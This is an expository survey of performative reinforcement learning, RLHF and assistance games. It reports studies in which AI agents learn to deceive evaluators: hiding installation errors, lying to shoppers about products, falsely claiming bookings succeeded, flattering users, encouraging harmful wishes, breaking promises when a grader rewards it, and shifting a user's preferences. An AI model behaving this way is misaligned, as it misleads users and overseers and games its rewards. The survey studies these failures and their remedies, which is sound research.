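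To rule out such cycles, Mandal and colleagues assume *sensitivity*, which means that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment. They describe a policy by its discounted number of visits to each state and action, d, and require that

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ εᵣ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ εₚ‖d − d′‖

They also subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the agent's objective, which keeps successive policies from jumping. With S states, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalized objective if

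λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

This guarantee is weak in practice. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be about 2 million. If no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much smaller penalties worked in simulations. Mandal and colleagues had an agent steer a figure across a grid while simulated followers could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge only when the followers responded very sharply to small differences in value.

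People may also need time to adjust. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as on the current policy. If the agent keeps its policy, the environment gradually settles. For example, if each round closes half of the remaining gap between the environment and its settled state, about 3% of the original gap is left after five rounds. Rank and colleagues therefore adapt a method that keeps each policy for several rounds before retraining, for much the same reason that Arora and colleagues use batches. Their own version also trains on data from the earlier rounds instead of discarding them. In their simulations, it converged considerably faster than the alternatives.

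### Aiming for the optimal policy

Retraining is meant to reach a stable policy, even where a better one exists. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first algorithm that provably reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. It deploys slightly different policies, compares their returns after the environment has responded to each, and uses the differences to estimate which changes to the policy would raise the return. This estimate includes the policy's effect on people's behaviour, which retraining leaves out. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive a formula for the slope of the return that accounts for the same effect.

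Chen and Huang make stronger assumptions than retraining requires. The environment must change smoothly with the policy, without kinks, and every policy must visit every state at least a minimum share of the time. They also add a bonus for randomizing, which must be large compared with the environment's response. The policy is therefore optimal for the objective that includes the bonus. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is also harder to check than stability. A developer can test whether a policy is stable using only the environment it creates, but confirming that it is optimal would require knowing how people respond to every other policy.

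### Mixtures of policies

An agent can sometimes avoid the sensitivity assumption by choosing at random among several policies. For prediction problems such as the navigation app, Farina and Perdomo prove that if an algorithm has sublinear standard regret, a random choice among all the models it has deployed becomes stable, however people respond. For example, the app could predict the average of all past congestion instead of the latest value. Its predictions would then settle close to ½, some just above and some not, and no single prediction would have done noticeably better on the resulting data.

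Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this result carries over to reinforcement learning only in part. The agent draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. There are two versions of stability:

- *Global stability* means that no single alternative policy would have earned more on average in the environments that the mixture creates.
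- *Local stability* looks at each state separately. It asks what the agent would gain by acting differently there and then returning to the deployed policy, and weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it.

Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability with no assumption about how the environment responds. After each deployment, it raises the probability of actions with high values, and does so faster in states that the policy visits often. With S states and A actions, the possible gain that remains after T deployments is at most

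√(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)²

For ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, this bound falls to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, after about 35,000 deployments, or 95 years at one deployment a day.

Sometimes no mixture can be globally stable. Mandal proves this with a *survival chain*, which he generated with the AI model Claude Fable 5. In its simplest version, an agent has to pass two stages and chooses action 1 or action 2 at each. One action is safe at both stages, and the other always fails. If the agent passes both stages, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise it receives nothing. The environment responds to the agent's policy by setting the safe action to the one that gives the policy the lower chance of passing both stages.

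Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability y₁ at the first stage and y₂ at the second. It survives with probability y₁y₂ if action 1 is safe and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) if action 2 is. The product of these two numbers is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most ¼. The agent can get as close as it likes to ¼ with a mixture of two policies that both choose almost evenly, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2. Each action is then safe in half of the episodes. In those episodes, alternative policies would have survived with these probabilities:

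| Alternative policy | If action 1 is safe | If action 2 is safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose evenly at both stages | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Action 1 at the first stage, then choose evenly | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Choose evenly, then action 1 at the second stage | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Action 1 at both stages | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The mixture is locally stable in the limit, because changing one stage gains nothing, but it is not globally stable, because changing both stages together doubles the chance of survival. No other mixture is globally stable either. In every mixture, one of the actions is safe at least half of the time. An agent that always took that action would survive at least half of the time, while an agent that follows the mixture survives at most a quarter of the time.

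However, an agent that actually switched to action 1 at both stages would never survive, because action 2 would then be the safe one. The near-even mixture already earns almost as much as any policy can. Global stability thus has the same flaw as standard regret, because it judges an alternative policy by how the environment responded to a different one. In practice, developers who study the logs will always find a policy that seems twice as good, but that policy will earn nothing if they deploy it.

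Mandal also proves that an agent can get close to global stability if the transition functions for all policies lie within a small distance ε of a single reference function. This means people can change how they reward the agent in any way, but can hardly change how they act. The remaining error is at most γε/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 9 out of a largest possible return of 10, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. Mandal's lower bound for agents with limited data is only about 0.01 in that case, so a much better guarantee may be possible.

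### Do people meet the conditions?

Researchers do not appear to have tested any of these guarantees on people. The experiments by Mandal and colleagues and by Rank and colleagues used simulated responses that followed fixed formulas. The existing human evidence on the guarantees' assumptions is not encouraging.

Real responses can be abrupt, contrary to the sensitivity assumption. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. The jump comes from the schools' rule, not the students' psychology, but it still affects an algorithm that retrains on the data.

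Mandal's result on local stability allows for such jumps, but it requires that the environment depend only on the current policy and respond to the one drawn for that episode. Drivers who cannot tell which style a car is using today, as in the trial that Bell and colleagues describe, will respond to the mixture of styles, a case that Mandal excludes.

People also respond to the way an agent learns. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that participants in two listening sessions changed their behaviour according to how they believed a music service's recommendation algorithm worked, even though the instructions gave them only minor hints. Nearly half said they did similar things on the platforms they normally use, and some browsed in incognito mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The framework of Mandal and colleagues cannot represent this, because M(π)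 depends on the current policy and not on the rule that will produce the next one. If listeners skip a song they enjoy so that the service will not recommend more like it, retraining will treat the skip as evidence that they disliked it.

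## What goes wrong when the human also supplies the reward?

A listener who skips an enjoyable song gives the music service a misleading reward. Many agents depend on such judgements because nobody can write down a formula for good advice or a helpful answer. An agent that learns its reward from misleading judgements may pursue the wrong goal very competently, whereas an agent with a wrong model of how people drive still pursues the right goal, though badly.

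### From comparisons to a reward function

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which developers have used to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other language models. In its simple form it has four steps:

1. The agent produces pairs of *trajectories*. A trajectory is everything that happens in one attempt at a task.
2. A person, the *evaluator*, picks the better trajectory in each pair.
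3. An algorithm finds the reward function that best explains the evaluator's choices.
4. The agent learns a policy that earns as much as possible under this reward function.

The third step needs a human model. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write as

P(s preferred to s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

Here s and s′ are whole trajectories, G is the return, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better trajectory. With β = 1, a trajectory worth 2 more than another wins 88% of comparisons. The algorithm inverts the formula, so if evaluators pick one trajectory over another 88% of the time, it computes that the first is worth ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, more. Enough comparisons determine every return up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

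This calculation attributes every difference in how often evaluators choose a trajectory to a difference in its return. It therefore assumes that evaluators see everything that happened, correctly understand the world and the agent, and, like an oblivious human, judge a trajectory the same way whatever policy produced it.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who rate ChatGPT's answers don't see the web pages it read to produce them. The physician discussed earlier knew things that the agent did not, but here the agent has the hidden information. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator sees only an observation o of the trajectory s and forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the trajectory was s′. The evaluator then judges by the expected return under this belief:

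G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's feedback as a judgement of s itself. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF learns G_obs, the return as it appears to the evaluator, instead of the true return G. The agent then learns the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that hides any error message, in which case failure subtracts 6. If the log shows only the driver installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

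Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. The evaluator then values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the agent installs CUDA and hides errors, its true expected return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but its expected return as judged by the evaluator is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The next table also gives the figures for an installation that works only 10% of the time and an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with 90% probability.

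| After installing the drivers | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The agent learns to hide errors from the trusting evaluator, although showing them would be better. With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like a cover-up. The agent therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten and shows the errors to prove that it is hiding nothing.

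Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the agent's return by more on average, and that the policy looks better to the evaluator.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the agent's return by less on average, but that the true return is lower.

They prove that when the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the one that looks best must show at least one of these failures. Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. In the first case, the agent would stop hiding errors once the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, but in the second case, suspicion causes the failure.

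An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled. If they knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, they would conclude from a log showing only the GPU drivers that the CUDA installation had failed, and would correctly value the policy at 3. The evaluator in the example can be deceived because their beliefs do not respond to the agent's policy, whereas human drivers caused problems for the self-driving car because they did respond to its policy.

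### When can the true return still be recovered?

If the designers know what evaluators believe after each observation, they can build these beliefs into the algorithm. The algorithm can then infer from comparisons the expected return evaluators assign to each observation, up to a constant. But two different return functions may give the same expected return for every observation. Evaluators would make the same choices under both, so no amount of feedback could distinguish them.

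Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the true return, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The set im Γ contains all return functions that some reward function can produce. The set ker B contains all changes to the return that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. The condition therefore means that any change to the rewards that alters the returns also alters the evaluator's judgements.

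The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives 1,000 for success with the hiding command and correspondingly less for success without it fits the feedback just as well, but an agent trained on it would hide errors.

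In tests with a simulated evaluator, modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four settings where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, with the trusting evaluator in the table, the agent still hid errors. The agent found the best policy with the suspicious evaluator, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the feedback was ambiguous there too. They prove that when the feedback is not ambiguous, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

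But evaluators can hardly assign a probability to every possible trajectory. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume instead that people think in *features*, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated hand sometimes only hovered between the camera and the ball, and evaluators approved because they believed it was holding the ball.

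Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a video in which the hand seems to hold the ball, and 0 to one in which it is clearly beside it. Standard RLHF would give the first video's trajectory 10 points whatever really happened. Designers who know that the evaluator believed "near and grasped" in the first case and "near" in the second can work out that being near is worth 0 and grasping is worth 10. If the hand in the first video was only hovering near the ball, they can then correctly give that trajectory 0. If every video had looked like a successful grasp, they would know only that the two features are worth 10 together. Lang and Forré show that the return can be determined if every combination of features that can occur is a linear combination of the beliefs evaluators form across all observations.

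Nobody has a full list of the features that people use. Lang and Forré prove that a different list can be used instead if designers can translate it linearly into the evaluator's features in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest looking for one in the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is theoretical and they have not tested it on people.

Designers could also spend extra resources to let evaluators observe some trajectories in full, or let evaluators ask the agent what it did. Asking helps only if evaluators can get truthful answers, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

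### Feedback that depends on the agent's current policy

Even evaluators who see everything may judge the same action differently as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of this. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people watched a series of good, average and bad policies, and their feedback depended on the quality of those they had already seen.

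Such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose an action is worth 6 in some state. A trainer praises it (+2) while the agent's policy is worth 4 in that state, and criticizes it (−2) once the policy is worth 8. An agent that treats this feedback as reward would conclude that the environment had changed, even though only its own policy had.

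MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats the feedback as an estimate of the advantage instead. It makes actions more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. They report that it converges to a local optimum when the feedback depends on the learner's current policy. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

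But a designer may not know what kind of feedback a trainer will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform poorly whether the feedback is about rewards, the policy or advantages. They proved that a modified version converges for each of the three, but the proof doesn't cover trainers whose feedback fits none of them.

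### Wrong beliefs about the agent

Evaluators may also judge an action by what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An evaluator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns this preference but still makes steering errors after training, it may go over the edge.

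In this model, evaluators compare trajectories by the total advantage of the actions under the policy they believe the agent will follow. The ideal belief is the one whose feedback trains the best agent. Under simplifying assumptions, if the evaluator's estimate of an action value differs from the ideal one by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

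Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent took a random action some of the time, and simulated evaluators assumed a particular rate of random actions:

| Agent's actual rate of random actions | Average return if evaluators assume none | Average return if evaluators assume the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | −4.1 | −3.7 |
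| 50% | −8.5 | −7.4 |

Correct beliefs about the agent's reliability helped when the agent was very unreliable, but when it was unreliable 10% of the time, evaluators who wrongly assumed it was perfect produced a better agent.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their feedback by having 259 participants compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

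Participants who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident in. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs about an agent can change feedback, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

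In ordinary RLHF, evaluators can form beliefs about the agent's abilities from its own behaviour instead of an introductory video. They may reward caution when an early version is clumsy and risk when a later one is polished. The reward, and therefore the environment, then depends on the agent's policy. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling evaluators about the agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of feedback. However, the latest behaviour shows only what the agent can do now, and evaluators' beliefs should ideally be about what it will be able to do after training.

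### Wrong beliefs about the world

Evaluators can know an agent well and still misunderstand its surroundings. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested how this misunderstanding affects feedback in a randomized trial with 211 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. Some saw pictures of grass and others saw ice. The researchers then told them either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was always the same. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not discover how the ground really behaved.

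Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip, then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to stop the elf and make it replan. The instructions changed their beliefs about slipping, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. The effect mediated by beliefs was 0.59 standard deviations with grass and 0.33 with ice, not a significant difference. The effect also did not differ significantly between the kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not avoid the problem.

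The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the belief ratings did not capture. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground without recommending a route. The researchers also randomly assigned the instructions but not the beliefs. The evidence that instructions change feedback is therefore stronger than the evidence that changed beliefs are the reason.

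An agent that ignores such beliefs can misread what people want. If someone avoids a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the agent may conclude that they prefer the longer route. Shaheen and colleagues point to algorithms that estimate a person's reward function and beliefs about the world together. Watching the agent could also correct people's beliefs, but a cautious person may never let it try the shortcut.

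### Feedback before the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. They have to predict the outcome, and the agent can influence the prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways to value an interaction:

- *Foresight value* is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after talking to the agent.
- *Hindsight value* is the benefit expected from a model of the world that does not depend on what the agent said.

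Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the agent says so, the customer buys nothing and the true utility is 0. If the agent lies, the customer buys a television that doesn't meet the requirement and the true utility is −1. But the customer is still satisfied when the conversation ends, so training on ratings given at that point favours the lie.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping agents based on the language model Llama, with a larger Llama model playing the customers. When the customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. The researchers then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase. When the customers saw this simulation before giving feedback, satisfaction and true utility both rose.

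Two hundred people then tried the trained agents:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is almost the same for both agents, so a shop that collected only immediate ratings would not notice that one of them was misleading its customers.

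The simulated outcomes may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that the agent has no incentive to exploit the errors, because nothing it tells the customer changes the simulation. They concede that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product met their needs, but people who bought nothing received no new information. Hindsight of this kind would therefore not expose an agent that talked customers out of good purchases.

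### An incentive to change the evaluator

Hindsight feedback assumes that the person wants the same things before and after the agent acts. But when that person also supplies the reward, the agent may be able to get more reward by changing what the person wants. Its actions can affect the person's moods and memories, and some of these effects raise later rewards. Reinforcement learning favors any actions that raise the return, and an MDP does not distinguish serving a person better from making the person easier to please.

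Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic reward MDP*. It adds a variable θ for everything in the person's mind that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The state and θ change together, and each θ has its own reward function:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

This resembles the earlier driver example, in which the state was expanded to include drivers' moods. Including θ in the state is enough to predict what a person will do, but it does not determine which θ we should use to evaluate the result.

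In one example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob values seeing the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the reward at each step reflects Bob's values at that time, an agent that shows him conspiracy theories ten times in a row earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have this kind of objective.

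Another option is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. The agent then leaves him alone if he starts out uninterested. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the agent may do nothing in many situations.

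A shorter horizon can help, because an agent that considers only the next step would not accept the initial −100. However, it can create other incentives to influence people. It also conflicts with the self-driving car's need, described earlier, to value distant rewards so that it takes its reputation into account.

Some influence is beneficial. If the −100 were the misery of a first week of exercise and the +100 the pleasure of being fit, the same numbers would describe the influence of a good personal trainer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is acceptable. Designers have to make that judgement themselves, though using the model at least requires them to state whose preferences count.

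### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the agent learned |
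|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

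These behaviours have different causes. The false booking claims are deceptive inflation, because users could not see the error. Conversations in the therapy and political settings had only one exchange, so the agent exploited wishes and opinions users already had. The risky-action setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the agent steered the user towards an experience that would improve later ratings.

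In a further test, only 2% of the users in therapy-style chats gave exploitable feedback, and their background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the agent. The agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice, so the problem would be hard to find by checking a random sample of conversations.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests, so the agent looked safer than it was. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model worked somewhat better, but the agent sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

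Williams and colleagues simulated their users and admit that the feedback in the risky-action setting was unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of users with exploitable feedback is enough to cause the problem. A case involving real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Because the update combined several changes, the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

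### Learning to please an automated grader

Developers now also train language models with *graders*, automated processes that score the model's output, for example by running tests on its code. A grader has no moods or opinions to manipulate, but it can still reward something its designers didn't intend. An agent may then learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*.

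Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking agent and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature f and that another party, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies produce f is the *grader gap*, which their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines as

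grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool.

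| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In the first column, the agent also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

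To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less strongly.

The versions of o3 came from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises, so they also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The released o3 had further training, so the figures do not describe it. But the figures are direct evidence that an agent's honesty can come to depend on what it expects to be rewarded for.

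More training of the same kind may not solve the problem. A reward-seeking agent that predicts the grader correctly receives full reward, so training has nothing to correct. If developers penalize a particular misdeed, the agent may learn only that graders penalize it. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring reward-seeking throughout training, since a reward-seeking agent can also do well on the safety tests developers run at the end.

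## How do assistance games make the human a player?

An agent that learns from ratings can do well by pleasing the rater. An *assistance game* is meant to remove this incentive by separating the reward from the feedback. The agent's reward is defined by what the human actually wants, and ratings, commands and gestures are only evidence about it. The human is a second decision-maker who shares this reward and may choose actions partly to teach the agent what they want. Other models are needed for people with aims of their own, such as the driver on the narrow road.

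### From a hidden goal to a second player

The idea grew out of software that helps people with everyday tasks. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied an agent that offers shortcuts while a computer user clicks through folders. They used a *hidden-goal MDP*, which Fern and Tadepalli had introduced earlier in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. This model is a POMDP in which the only hidden part of the state is the person's goal. It includes a policy π for the person, which gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. The agent observes the person's actions and infers the likely goal by Bayes' rule.

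Even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning in POMDPs generally. The proof relies on people whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues therefore analysed an easier case, in which the person is competent alone, accepts any help that suits the goal and can ignore the rest without penalty. In this case, an agent that always offers the help most likely to be useful right now does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. With eight equally likely goals, it misses at most three chances to help on average.

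A hidden-goal MDP assumes an oblivious human, because the human's policy π is fixed before the agent's policy is chosen. It therefore leaves out a user who knows about the agent and opens a particular folder to make the destination obvious.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed π and made the human a player. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from behaviour that it assumes to be optimal or nearly so. Their game keeps the set of states S and the discount factor γ of an MDP, and both players observe the state. The other parts are:

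- The human and the agent each have their own set of actions, and each sees what the other does.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) is the probability of the next state after the human does a_H and the agent does a_A.
- R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) is the reward, which both players share. It depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know these probabilities, but only the human sees the actual θ.

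A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected discounted reward. Both policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The agent never observes the reward. The agent shares the human's reward without copying the human's desires. If the human wants coffee, the agent earns reward when the human gets coffee, not when the agent gets some itself.

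### Tea or coffee

Suppose a human wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The human first waits or points towards the kitchen, and the agent then makes one drink. Waiting earns 1 and pointing earns 0, because pointing takes effort. The right drink earns 3 and the wrong one 0.

A human who ignores the agent always waits. The agent learns nothing from this and has to guess, so the expected total is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. If both follow the convention "wait means tea, point means coffee", a tea drinker gets 1 + 3 = 4 and a coffee drinker gets 0 + 3 = 3, for an average of 3.5. If the human follows this convention and the agent follows the opposite one, every drink is wrong and the average is 0.5.

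| Human's policy | Agent always makes tea | Agent takes waiting to mean tea | Agent takes waiting to mean coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wait for tea, point for coffee | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for coffee, point for tea | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The first row shows the limit of putting the human inside the environment. If the human's rule is "always wait", no agent can earn more than 2.5, however much data it has. Earning 3.5 requires the human to act differently as well.

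Researchers call the human's behaviour *pedagogic* when the human takes into account what the agent will learn from it. For example, a coffee drinker who points gives up 1 now to get a drink worth 3. The agent is *pragmatic* when it interprets the human's actions as deliberate signals. A *literal* agent assumes that the human is only doing the task.

Choosing the convention is difficult. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that two actions can have two possible interpretations, each stable once both players adopt it. If the human and the agent each pick a convention by coin toss, they average 2.0, which is less than they would get if the human ignored the agent. Signalling does better than ignoring the agent only if their conventions match more than two thirds of the time.

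One convention can be better than the other if the human wants one drink more often. If the human wants tea 80% of the time, letting "wait" mean tea earns 3.8, and letting it mean coffee earns 3.2. If the human always waits and the agent always makes tea, they earn 3.4. Two players who have settled on the worse convention may stay there, since neither gains by switching alone. Always waiting and always making tea is also a Nash equilibrium, because pointing achieves nothing if the agent makes tea regardless.

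### The reduction to a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| states, where Θ is the set of possible values of θ. In their proof, a hypothetical coordinator sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human then applies the rule to the actual θ.

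The tea-or-coffee game has four such rules: always wait, always point, and the two conventions. After the human acts, the coordinator updates the probability of tea. Waiting raises that probability from ½ to 1 if the rule was "wait for tea, point for coffee", but leaves it at ½ if the rule was "always wait".

In an assistance game, the human's rule is part of the solution rather than part of the transition function, as it was in the POMDPs described earlier. The theorem also means the agent needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. General algorithms for cooperative games in which both players have private information take doubly exponential time. Assistance games of this kind are exponentially easier to solve because θ is the only private information.

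Assistance games are still difficult to solve. If the human has ten actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 10¹⁰ rules at every step. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that later algorithms, such as AssistanceZero, perform well in experiments but have not been proven to play optimally. The coordinator also can't make a real person follow a rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow an agreed plan is infeasible, and they leave open how two separate players would arrive at one.

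### Why an expert should not demonstrate like an expert

Designers of robots that learn from demonstrations usually assume that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a demonstration is often the wrong way to teach, even when the robot expects one.

In one assistance game, a human chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the agent watches. The agent then chooses to make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

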